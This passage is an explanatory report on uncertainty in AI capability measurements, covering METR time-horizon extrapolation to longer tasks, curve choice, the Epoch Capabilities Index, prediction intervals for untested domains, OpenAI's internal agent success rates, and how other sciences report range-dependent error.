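On 29 November 2026, ErnestScribbler published a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong that estimated how errors in the times people take to complete tasks affect METR's time horizons and their trend. It considered uncertainty from small numbers of attempts, tasks that no person completed, and failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages. Several variations of the analysis changed the horizons a lot, but every variation changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

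Uncertainty in human times widens the intervals by 14%. If this uncertainty is independent of the other errors, it is a little over half as large as the total error the intervals otherwise include, because 1.14² is about 1 + 0.55². But slightly wider intervals do not correct a bias that affects many tasks in the same direction.

A systematic error as large as the spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, close to the factor of 2.2 that corresponds to one standard deviation in Barry's figures for single attempts. This gives a rough idea of how much the horizons depend on whom METR hires.

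Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. Suppose two people finish a task in three hours and two others give up after six. The average of the successful times is three hours, but half the people needed more than six hours or could not do the task at all. Leaving out their attempts makes the task look too short. But someone who fails after misreading the instructions provides little evidence about how long the task takes, so counting every failure could make it look too long.

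For the strongest AI models, this correction goes in the opposite direction from Barry's. Applying Barry's 36% reduction and then this 40% increase to Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon gives 10.8 hours. This is only a rough guide because the two corrections come from separate analyses and might interact, but it shows why Barry's lower figure can't safely replace the published one.

The doubling time is less sensitive because it depends on the ratios between horizons. If every horizon is too long by the same factor, the line on METR's chart moves up but its slope stays the same. With a doubling time of 131 days, a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so it shifts the date when the trend reaches a given horizon by about five months. Independent errors in individual horizons also affect the trend less, because they partly cancel when a line is fitted to many points.

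Errors that grow with task length do not cancel in this way, because the estimated horizons of newer AI models depend more on the longest tasks. At METR's rate, horizons double about 8.4 times in three years. If overestimated task lengths had gradually inflated the horizons over that period, until the newest were twice their true length, one of those doublings would not be real, and the true doubling time would be about 150 days. Barry's correction may address an error of this kind, because it mainly affects the most recent models.

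A robust doubling time also doesn't determine the shape of the trend. Jonas Moss, in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026), fitted four reasonable trends to METR's data. All four matched the data about equally well and were similar for the past, but their forecasts differed greatly.

ErnestScribbler could not test for one bias that could change the doubling time, because the available data do not show which people attempted which tasks. METR may have given harder tasks to stronger professionals, who would finish them faster. The long tasks would then look too short compared with the easy ones, so METR would underestimate the newest horizons, and the true doubling time would be shorter than 131 days. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the missing data.

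## What can be said about tasks harder than any tested

No task in METR's January 2026 suite takes people more than about 30 hours. To estimate how an AI model would do on a 100-hour task, an evaluator has to assume something beyond the data. Assuming only that average success doesn't rise as tasks get longer gives a wide range. Fitting a curve gives a single number, but another curve that fits the same results about as well can give a very different one.

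### A limit that needs no curve

Suppose an AI model solves 40% of the tasks in the hardest band tested, which covers tasks of 8 to 30 hours. If average success never rises with task length, the model's success rate at 30 hours is at most 40%, because the band's average includes shorter tasks. For any longer task length, the rate is also at most 40% and could be as low as 0%.

The 40% is itself an estimate. If it comes from 12 of 30 tasks, the Wilson interval runs from 25% to 58%, and the range for longer tasks grows to 0–58%.

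The same assumption constrains the time horizon. If the true rate in the band is 40%, the 50% horizon must be under 30 hours. If the rate is 60%, the horizon must be over 8 hours but has no upper limit.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents succeeded on 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. If the success rate doesn't rise with task length, the agents would succeed on at most 35% of tasks longer than eight hours.

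This holds only if the mix of tasks stays similar. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. If most tasks over eight hours involved monitoring, average success could rise above 35% even if no type of task got easier as it got longer.

Extrapolation also assumes that tasks that take people longer are still harder for AI models beyond the tested range. Nguyen and Fithian's definition of the time horizon assumes that success always falls as tasks get longer, since otherwise the curve could cross 50% more than once. The assumption is least safe for long projects that people can split up. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, but many real projects are only partly divisible. For this reason, Cotra doubts that the time horizon will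 remain useful for work that takes several weeks. A 200-hour project made of two-hour pieces that an AI model can check separately may be easier for it than 30 hours of debugging in which every fix reveals a new problem.

The limit also applies only to the average success rate across tasks. An AI model that solves 10% of 100-hour tasks may solve the same 10% every time, so a low average doesn't rule out success on a particular dangerous task.

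### What a logistic curve adds

A logistic curve assumes that each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by the same factor. In OpenAI's figures, the odds fall from 0.85 to 0.54 between the two bands, a factor of 1.58. Dividing by 1.58 again gives odds of 0.34, or a success rate of 25%, on tasks of eight to 16 hours. Assuming a logistic curve therefore narrows the range of 0–35% to a single estimate.

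METR's logistic curve for Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. These two horizons determine the whole curve:

1. From 1 hour 10 minutes to 12 hours is 3.36 doublings, over which the odds fall from 4 to 1. Each doubling therefore divides the odds by 4^(1/3.36), or 1.51.
2. From 12 to 100 hours is another 3.06 doublings, so the odds at 100 hours are 1/1.51^3.06, or 0.28.
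3. The success rate at 100 hours is 0.28/1.28, or 22%.

Fitting all AI models with the same slope gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 36 minutes. Each doubling of task length then divides the odds of success by 1.79, so the predicted success rate on 100-hour tasks is 11%.

The Weibull curve comes from survival analysis, the statistics of how long people live or machines run. It models the success rate at task length t as exp(−(t/λ)^κ), where λ sets the time scale and κ the shape. Its 50% and 80% horizons for Opus 4.6 are about 11.2 hours and 1 hour 8 minutes, close to those of METR's curve. These horizons imply κ = 0.49.

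| Task length | METR's logistic curve | Logistic, shared slope | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 81% | 86% | 81% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 65% | 66% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 25% | 32% |
| 100 hours | 22% | 11% | 13% |
| 1,000 hours | 7% | 2% | 0.2% |

These percentages are simple calculations from the horizons that Barry reported in March 2026, not figures that METR published. They leave out the sampling error in those horizons.

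METR's curve and the Weibull curve are almost identical up to four hours. At 100 hours they differ by nine points, and at 1,000 hours METR's curve predicts more than 30 times as many successes. Theory doesn't favor either one. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to a set of mathematical programming problems, describes the logistic curve as "a convenient functional form" that doesn't explain how reasoning gets worse with difficulty.

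### How easy tasks affect predictions for hard ones

The fitting software finds the curve that makes the observed results most probable. If a curve predicts 99.9% success on an easy task and the AI model fails it, that failure multiplies the probability of the results by 0.001, about the same penalty as ten failures on tasks with even odds. Such a failure therefore lowers the fitted curve's predictions for easy tasks. Because the curve has only two parameters, this flattens the whole curve and raises its predictions for long tasks.

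Barry tested this by changing every result for Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. This hypothetical model is at least as good as the real one on every task. Yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. With horizons of nine and two hours, the predicted success rate at 100 hours falls from 22% to about 10%.

A few failures on tasks that take minutes can roughly double the success rate the curve predicts on 100-hour tasks. That is hard to defend, because an AI model may fail a very easy task for reasons that have little to do with long projects, such as an ambiguous instruction. Among the AI models Barry examined, only Opus 4.6 had a much lower 50% horizon after the change, probably because its horizon was closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks. Weaker AI models fail many long tasks, and those failures constrain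 that end of the curve.

### Barry's alternative curves

Barry fitted about ten other curves to the results for Opus 4.6. One capped success at 99.5%, so that a slip on an easy task would affect the fit less. Others had thicker tails or were fitted by minimizing squared error, which also reduces the influence of such slips. The most flexible let the data determine the shape, for example by averaging the success rate over all tasks within a factor of two of a given length.

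Among the reasonable methods, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of about two. Most alternatives produced a shorter 50% horizon for recent AI models than METR's curve did, and often a longer 80% horizon.

Barry compared the curves by leaving out one task family at a time and predicting its results from the others. The shared-slope curve predicted best. METR's curve, the Weibull curve and several others were about equally good. This comparison is a reason to give the 11% figure more weight than the 22% figure at 100 hours, though not a strong one, because none of the held-out tasks was longer than 30 hours.

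The choice of curve matters fairly little for the 50% horizon. A factor of 1.5 is well within METR's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and the choice of tasks can matter more. Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because of a handful of machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. The choice of curve matters more for predictions far from 50%, where fewer results constrain it.

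### Horizons at 80% and 99% success

Many users need an AI model that almost never fails. The logistic curve also gives a 99% horizon, the task length at which the odds of success are 99 to 1. With METR's slope, this horizon is 11.1 doublings below 12 hours, or about 19 seconds. The shared-slope curve gives about two minutes, and the Weibull curve gives about eight seconds.

METR doesn't report 99% horizons. It says that estimating them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that the results would be very sensitive to the method and to broken tasks. Even if an AI model solved every task, it would take 381 tasks of about the same length for the Wilson lower limit on its success rate to reach 99%. METR's suite has 228 tasks of all lengths. If one task in 100 is broken, even a perfect AI model will score only 99%.

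Estimates at high reliability also depend on how the risk of failure builds up during a task. Suppose an AI model has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of human work. If its 50% horizon were 12 hours, its 99% horizon would be ten minutes, and it would solve only 0.3% of 100-hour tasks. The data for Opus 4.6 count against this assumption, which implies an 80% horizon of almost four hours, over three times METR's estimate. But the risk could change during a task in many ways. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that time-horizon curves can't identify how it changes, though repeated runs can. It cites a preprint by Pranay Mahendrakar, *Three hazards under one horizon* (2026), which concludes that assumptions about how the risk changes barely affect the trend in 50% horizons but affect every high-reliability forecast.

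In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (February 2026), Jonas Moss argued that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. Moss's statistical model gives each task its own difficulty. In this model, a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for AI models as an average task 4.7 times as long.

Such a spread in difficulty matters more at an 80% success rate than at 50%, where the effects of easier and harder tasks on the average cancel. Suppose an AI model has an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty for its length. If half the tasks of that length are easier and half are harder, by the same amount in log-odds, its chances might be 95% on the easier tasks and 47% on the harder ones. Its average success rate is then 71%, because the harder tasks lower the average more than the easier ones raise it.

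Moss distinguishes the "typical" horizon, for tasks of average difficulty, from the "marginal" horizon, for a randomly chosen task. The marginal horizon is the relevant one for someone about to give an AI model a new task. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, the typical 80% horizon was 21 minutes and the marginal one was 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's original figure of about 15 minutes.

In the discussion below the post, METR staff replied that their curve already reflects the spread, because they fit it to all the tasks of each length, easy and hard. Moss accepted that METR's figure was not the typical horizon. Barry had also built a statistical model that used the marginal definition, and it gave recent AI models 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Barry suspected that Moss's spread included errors in the estimated task lengths, which would make the marginal horizon too short.

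A tenfold correction therefore seems unjustified. Still, for an AI model that was probably Opus 4.5, Moss's marginal estimate was about five minutes and METR's was 42 minutes. Barry's results suggest that even 42 minutes may be too short. Anyone who uses an 80% horizon to decide what to delegate should treat it as much less certain than the 50% horizon.

### What a bootstrap of one curve leaves out

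METR's interval leaves out model-form uncertainty because the bootstrap fits a logistic curve to every resample, so the fitted curves vary in position and slope but not in shape.

More data of the same kind would not solve this. With a million tasks of up to 30 hours, each curve would give an extremely narrow bootstrap interval for success at 100 hours, but the intervals could still be centered on different success rates. The extra tasks would show which curve fits best up to 30 hours but would provide no direct evidence about longer tasks.

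Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance to expect the roughly straight relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time to continue for longer tasks. It already has a flat stretch between two and 30 minutes. If it were also flat from 30 to 100 hours, the success rate on METR's curve for Opus 4.6 would stay at 37% over that range instead of falling to 22%. If it were twice as steep there, the rate would fall to 12%.

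Some evaluators assume results for tasks harder than any they tested. In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* tested an OpenAI model on 31 benchmarks without letting it write out its reasoning. The model scored at least 98% on ten of them. Its fitted time horizon was 150 minutes, with an interval from 13 minutes to far beyond the range of the tasks. The evaluators then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of two to 96 hours, and assumed the model would fail them all. The horizon fell to 19 minutes, with an interval from eight minutes to one hour.

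The evaluators published a table showing how much the result depended on this assumption. With one imaginary benchmark instead of ten, the upper limit rose to 219 hours. A commenter objected convincingly that the real data were compatible with 60% success on tasks of two to four hours. The assumption may be reasonable for tasks of several days, but the one-hour upper limit comes from the invented failures, and readers could easily mistake it for a measurement.

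### Three ways to handle uncertainty about the curve

An envelope reports the lowest and highest predictions from all the curves that fit about equally well. For Opus 4.6 at 100 hours, the three curves in the table give 11–22%. A fuller version would compute a bootstrap interval for each curve and report the outermost limits. An envelope is easy to understand and shows how much the curves disagree, but it has no stated coverage, and its width depends on which curves the evaluator considers. Including the curve with a constant risk of failure would extend the range down to 0.3%. An evaluator who leaves that curve out should give the reason, which here is that it fits the 80% horizon badly.

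Model averaging combines the predictions into one estimate. If curve k has weight w_k, prediction p_k and standard error s_k, then

average p̄ = Σ w_k p_k, and variance = Σ w_k ( s_k² + (p_k − p̄)² ).

The second term in the variance adds the disagreement between the curves to the sampling error. With equal weights, the three curves average 15% at 100 hours, and the disagreement between them alone gives a standard deviation of five percentage points. If each curve also had a standard error of eight points, the total standard deviation would be about nine points.

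The weights are the weak point of averaging because they are largely a matter of judgment beyond the tested range. Evaluators can base them on how well each curve predicts held-out results, but a curve that predicts well up to 30 hours may be wrong at 100. Moss acknowledges this in an example on growth trends, which gives two accelerating trends a weight of one half each because the imagined forecaster has no preference between them. Averaging also hides disagreement between the curves if the evaluator reports only the average.

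The most cautious remedy is to report only a lower bound, such as a 50% horizon of more than five hours for Opus 4.6. This bound depends much less on the shape of the curve, because the suite has many tasks on both sides of five hours. A lower bound is the best choice for showing that an AI model has a capability, but a developer needs an upper bound to show that it lacks one, and an envelope is more useful for that than a single curve or an average.

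### Longer tasks and later AI models

Extrapolating in difficulty means estimating how an existing AI model would do on longer tasks than anyone has tested, whereas forecasting over time means estimating how good future models will be. Evaluators can check a forecast against each new release, but they can check an extrapolation to 100-hour tasks only by building such tasks.

The four growth trends that Moss fitted, with results up to GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, match the data about equally well, but the average dates at which they reach two 50% horizons are far apart:

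| Trend in ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential growth | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Quadratic, accelerating | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

These dates rely on both kinds of extrapolation, because they assume that the growth trend continues and that difficulty keeps rising with task length in the same way far beyond 30 hours. If difficulty stopped rising at 100 hours, an AI model could go from a 100-hour horizon to a much longer one with hardly any gain in ability.

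Later results have helped narrow down the trend. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data and concluded in February that the fastest growth was already over. METR objects that the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling. In November, some capabilities in METR's update were still improving exponentially, which counts against an early slowdown. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compared growth curves by how well they predicted data not used to fit them. For three of four measures, including METR's time horizon, it found strong evidence that progress had sped up compared with a single straight line from 2023 onward.

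None of this shows how Opus 4.6 would do on a 100-hour task. ErnestScribbler found that METR's doubling time is fairly robust to errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans, but even a well-measured doubling time is compatible with a success rate of either 11% or 22% at 100 hours.

Errors can also add up when a forecast involves several steps. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam examined estimates that convert scores on a general capability index into 80% time horizons. These horizons were 33 times as long as the tasks on which AI models reached 80% success inside OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those inside Google. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from extrapolation, because the companies' internal tasks are messier than METR's and their own experts may do them faster than METR's contractors would. But it is a good reason not to treat a converted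 horizon as the length of task that an AI model can complete at work.

### When a decision cannot wait

A developer may have to choose safeguards before anyone has built longer test tasks. Suppose an AI model could cause serious harm by completing a certain kind of 100-hour project, and that if it can complete the project, the harm from leaving out safeguards is 20 times the burden of adding them. Safeguards are then worth adding if the chance that the model can complete the project is above 5%.

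A range of 0–40% includes values on both sides of 5%, so the developer can't use it alone to decide whether safeguards are needed. The three curves give 11%, 13% and 22%, which are all above 5%, so the developer doesn't need to know which curve is right. Success could still drop sharply beyond 30 hours and make the safeguards unnecessary, but a developer who omitted them for that reason would be relying on a drop that nobody has observed. If the curves fell on both sides of 5%, building a few long tasks would help much more than refining the fit.

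Anthropic faces a similar problem with a different measurement. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company plans to have stronger security and internal monitoring in place by the time its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. In November 2026, METR's best estimate was that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), one of METR's main pieces of evidence was a capability index that had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

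The threshold of two lies well inside both ranges. If Anthropic waited until the lower limit passed two, it would probably add the safeguards long after it needed them. The best estimate and the upper limit are better guides for a precaution like this than the lower limit, even though they depend more on assumptions.

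## Uncertainty across domains, including untested ones

Longer tasks are usually harder, so an evaluator can start from results on 30-hour tasks when estimating performance on 100-hour tasks. Domains have no such order, so if an AI model solves 80% of coding tasks, that result alone doesn't rule out a score of 95% or 20% on legal tasks.

Most benchmarks measure some domains well, some thinly and others not at all. Suppose an AI model gets these results:

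| Domain | Tasks solved | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Coding (well measured) | 240 of 300 | 75–84% |
| Cybersecurity (thinly measured) | 3 of 6 | 19–81% |
| Law (unmeasured) | no tasks | none |

The overall score of 79% almost entirely reflects coding. More cybersecurity tasks would narrow the interval for that domain. For law, the evaluator has to either write some tasks or extrapolate from the other domains, and extrapolating requires an assumption about how much domains differ.

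### What the Epoch Capabilities Index averages away

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number for general capability. Epoch AI publishes it so that people can compare models released years apart, even when the older benchmarks have saturated. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the approach, which applies the two-parameter model from item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single items. Each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope, and each AI model gets a capability that determines its expected scores. No model has scores on every benchmark, but enough models have scores on several to link all the results on one scale. Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ECI of 130 and GPT-5 has 150. A model gets an ECI only if at least four of its adjusted scores lie between 10% and 90%.

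Each ECI comes with a 90% Bayesian interval. It covers uncertainty about the model's capability, about the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes, and about the noise in the scores, which the software estimates separately for each benchmark. It leaves out several other things:

- The two anchor models have no uncertainty by definition, so every other interval describes a position relative to them.
- The formula assumes that one number is enough. If an AI model is unusually good at math for its ECI, the software counts the surplus as noise. It also treats the noise in different benchmarks as independent, so ten similar math benchmarks can narrow the interval as much as ten benchmarks from ten domains.
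- A different choice of benchmarks could give a different index.

Two AI models can have the same ECI and very different strengths. Suppose an index had one math benchmark and one computer-use benchmark, with equal difficulty, slope and noise. A model that scored 80% on one and 50% on the other would get about the same index value as a model that scored two-thirds on both.

Epoch AI also converts ECI values back into expected scores. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and 72% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. The two benchmarks have the same estimated difficulty, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope. Individual models will deviate from these averages. If the noise on WeirdML has a standard deviation of ten points, roughly the center of Epoch AI's prior for a typical benchmark, a score anywhere from 40% to 80% would be unsurprising.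 The interval around the ECI does not include this scatter. Benchmarks outside the 41 have no estimated difficulty or slope, so even a very precise ECI cannot be converted into an expected success rate in law.

Epoch AI partly solves this problem by publishing separate indices for software engineering and math. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* estimates four abilities for each test-taker instead of one. It includes human test-takers, and some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI models, so no single order of difficulty fits both. Splitting the index leaves fewer benchmarks for estimating each score and usually widens the intervals, but this is worth accepting when a decision depends on one domain.

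### A prediction interval for a new domain

Suppose an AI model scores 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% in five domains, each with so many tasks that sampling error is negligible. A range for its success rate in a sixth domain follows from how much the five differ:

1. Convert the scores to log-odds, which gives 2.20, 1.39, 0.85, 0.41 and 0.
2. Compute their mean, m = 0.97, and their standard deviation, s = 0.86. The mean corresponds to a success rate of 72%.
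3. For k domains, the 95% interval for the average domain is m ± t × s/√k. With five domains, t is 2.78. It replaces the usual 1.96 because five scores give only a rough estimate of s.
4. The 95% prediction interval for one new domain is m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k).
5. Convert the limits back to percentages.

The interval for the average domain is about 47.5% to 88%, and the prediction interval for a new domain is about 16% to 97%. (On the percentage scale, the same calculation would give 22% to 118%, which is why the log-odds are useful here.)

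The 1/k under the square root in the prediction formula comes from uncertainty about the average, and the 1 comes from the new domain's difference from that average. Testing more domains shrinks only the 1/k. With 50 domains and the same spread, the interval for the average would be 67% to 77%, but the prediction interval would still be 31% to 94%. A lawyer deciding whether to use the AI model needs the prediction interval, and an evaluator who reports only the interval for the average will probably mislead that lawyer.

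If each domain had 20 tasks, roughly a third of the variance between the domain scores would come from chance. A hierarchical model, which is used for partial pooling, can separate this chance variation from real differences between domains.

The formula assumes that the new domain resembles a random draw from the same population as the tested ones, but evaluators choose domains where they can write tasks and check answers. A domain like legal negotiation often goes untested because its results are hard to score. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, has driven the gains in coding and math, where a program can check solutions. It is harder to apply where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, which is a reason to expect AI models to be weaker in domains like legal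 negotiation.

If that is right, success rates in untested domains will fall below 16% more often than the formula implies. Scores from checkable domains can't show this, whether there are five or 50 of them. An evaluator who uses the formula should therefore name the population of domains, for example "domains with automatically scored tasks", and give no interval for domains that are clearly outside it.

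### Success rates inside OpenAI

Success rates can differ widely even within one kind of work at one company. In a November 2026 report, OpenAI estimated that its agents' success rate without human intervention on two-to-four-hour research tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On four-to-eight-hour research tasks, the same measure rose from 13% to 35%.

OpenAI also broke the results down by type of task. The figures cover 1 August to 18 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The rates for technical questions and for environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT.

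| Type of task | Success without human intervention |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for systems that run finished models | 25% |

Success rates differ by up to 54 points between task types, compared with 11 points between the two difficulty bands in October. Some of the larger gap may be due to task length, if monitoring tasks are typically short. Rates differ less between broader categories. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Applying the prediction formula to the five rates in the table gives a range of 3% to 97% for a sixth type of task. That range is probably too wide, because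 news reports tend to pick the highest and lowest rates, but it shows that a success rate for "AI research" is little help in predicting success on a particular research task.

Researchers did not grade these tasks one by one. In a September report, OpenAI explained that it used an "agentic classifier", an AI system that looks for evidence of how each task turned out. OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes and left out chart points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. It updated the method for the November comparison, so some of these details may have changed.

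OpenAI's summary gives the rates without intervals and states the uncertainty in written caveats. If the 46% came from 50 independent sessions, its Wilson interval would be 33% to 60%. The real number of sessions is probably much larger, so other errors matter more than sampling error.

Leaving out tasks with unclear outcomes hides uncertainty that more sessions would not reduce. Suppose 20% of the tasks had unclear outcomes and the agents succeeded on 46% of the others. The success rate for all tasks could then be anywhere from 37%, if every unclear task failed, to 57%, if every one succeeded.

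Changes in the mix of tasks also create uncertainty. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that stronger AI models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the improvement. For example, if researchers gave agents only monitoring tasks and code for running finished models, and the share of monitoring tasks rose from 10% to 50%, overall success would rise from 30% to 52% even if the agents did not change. OpenAI's figures describe how delegation is going at the company, but they are weaker evidence of how fast the models are improving.

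The success rate also depends on whether tasks completed with human intervention count as successes. In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had involved at least one intervention, so counting them would give a much higher rate than excluding them.

### Time horizons in other domains

METR's main time horizons come from software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) estimated horizons on benchmarks in other areas, including science questions, math contests, video understanding, self-driving and operating a computer through its screen. In mid-2025, the best AI models had horizons of roughly an hour or more in software, science questions and math contests, but their horizons for operating a computer were 40 to 100 times shorter. These levels are now far out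 of date, but the differences between domains are still informative.

*Where's my ten minute AGI?* gives the figures behind the short horizon on OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks. People succeeded about 73% of the time and took a median of 112 seconds. The best AI systems at that time scored a little over 40%, so their 50% horizon was probably under two minutes. By contrast, AI systems could already quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read. METR reports similar exponential trends in the other domains it studied and expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

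In some of these domains, the time a problem takes humans poorly predicted how hard it was for AI models. Problems that take humans longer were much harder for models in competitive programming, but only slightly harder on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On Video-MME, a set of questions about videos, human time made almost no difference.

When success depends only weakly on task length, small changes in the success rate cause large changes in the horizon, as with METR's software tasks between two and 30 minutes. Suppose that each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by only 0.05. An AI model that solves 60% of one-minute tasks then has a 50% horizon of 4.6 hours, and one that solves 65% has a horizon of 89 hours. A five-point improvement in success therefore appears as a 19-fold increase in the horizon. In such a domain, evaluators should report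 the success rate and leave out the horizon.

Mertens and colleagues (2026) make the same point about slopes in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, a study of labor-market tasks. They collected thousands of evaluations from workers and related AI models' success to task length. If an improvement raises the log-odds of success by 0.4 at every length, the horizon doubles in a domain where each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds by 0.4, but becomes 16 times as long in a domain where each doubling lowers them by 0.1. A faster-growing horizon in one domain therefore doesn't show that AI models are improving faster there. Comparing success rates at the same task length avoids this problem.

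Workers judged the results, so the study could use several standards of quality: minimally sufficient, average and superior. For tasks of similar length, success was higher when the standard was lower. A program that checks code usually has one standard built in, but a success rate for drafting contracts is hard to interpret unless the evaluator states how good a draft has to be. Human ratings make it possible to measure such work, though differences between raters add an error that an automatic test doesn't have.

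### Do automatically scored tasks support claims about other work?

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. Much of the argument relies on differences METR had already listed between its tasks and real work. A program can score every task, which limits how open-ended the tasks can be. No task involves cooperating or competing with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes.

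METR's later results support part of this criticism. Its *June 2026 progress report* found that agents could recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, work that would take people weeks, but were significantly weaker on challenges requiring strategic judgment, stealth or predicting an adversary's actions. Newsroom America reports that for the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, METR asked AI models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in the same article, was not surprised and called for much more work of this kind.

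If METR's staff had judged ten evaluations and found none useful, the Wilson upper limit on the share that are useful would be 28%, and with 50 it would be 7%. It would also help to know how many human-designed evaluations the same staff would find useful. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* tested agents on an even smaller sample, the main questions of two unpublished papers, with thousands of dollars to spend. The agents did the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. With zero successes out of two, the upper limit is 66%. The direction is the same in all these tests, so the weakness is believable, but none of them estimates its size well.

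People who generalize from automatically scored tasks can also point to improvement in real work. In February 2026, a researcher at Epoch AI tested AI models on some of his own tasks, and they failed them all. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models scored 65% on a larger collection of the organization's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The two sets of tasks differ, and 65% is an average rubric score, not the share of tasks the models finished. Still, going from failing every task to scoring 65% in eight months is hard to reconcile with the view that progress is confined to tasks a program can check.

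Naam argues that benchmarks don't accurately predict either the level or the growth rate of AI performance inside AI companies. AI models reached 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, a figure Naam raised to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. On METR's benchmark, Claude Mythos Preview had reached 80% success on four-hour tasks early in the year. Naam also finds that the task length for 80% success at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

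OpenAI's own figures offer some support for both sides. Two success rates determine a logistic curve, so the rates for the two difficulty bands give a rough time horizon for each month, if each band counts as a single task length in its middle (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours):

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

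At METR's doubling time of 131 days, horizons would grow by a factor of 3.1 in those seven months. The 50% horizon grew by fairly close to that factor, but the 80% horizon hardly grew, because success improved more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve. Both horizons are far below those on METR's benchmark, where the 50% horizon had reached roughly 16 hours by May. These calculations are rough because the 80% horizons are far below the two-hour tasks at the lower end of the data, and changes in what researchers delegated could account for some of the growth.

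Results on automatically scored tasks seem to be better evidence that AI models are improving at other work than of how well they do it now. Even the evidence about improvement comes mostly from software and research organizations, whose work is more like the benchmarks than nursing or legal negotiation is. An evaluator with only coding results could reasonably expect the next AI model to be better at drafting contracts too, but would need to test it on contracts to state a success rate. Even 20 contract-drafting tasks, graded by lawyers against a stated standard, would be better evidence of that rate than another thousand coding tasks.

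## How other sciences report error by range, and where the analogies fail

Calibration laboratories, analytical chemists, particle physicists and climate scientists also make estimates that are precise in one part of a range and poor or missing in another. Each field has its own format for reporting this. Educational testing, the field most similar to AI evaluation, uses the conditional standard error. AI evaluators could easily copy most of these formats, but the formats rely on things that AI evaluation may lack, such as a fixed unit, samples of known strength, or laws that hold outside the tested range.

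### Calibration laboratories

A factory that relies on a voltmeter periodically sends it to a calibration laboratory. The laboratory compares the meter with a more accurate instrument and issues a certificate listing the errors it found and their uncertainty. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for calibration laboratories, requires laboratories to evaluate the uncertainty of every calibration.

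An accredited laboratory also has a public list of what it can measure and how well. ILAC (2020), the global association of accreditation bodies, allows five ways to state the uncertainty over a range of values:
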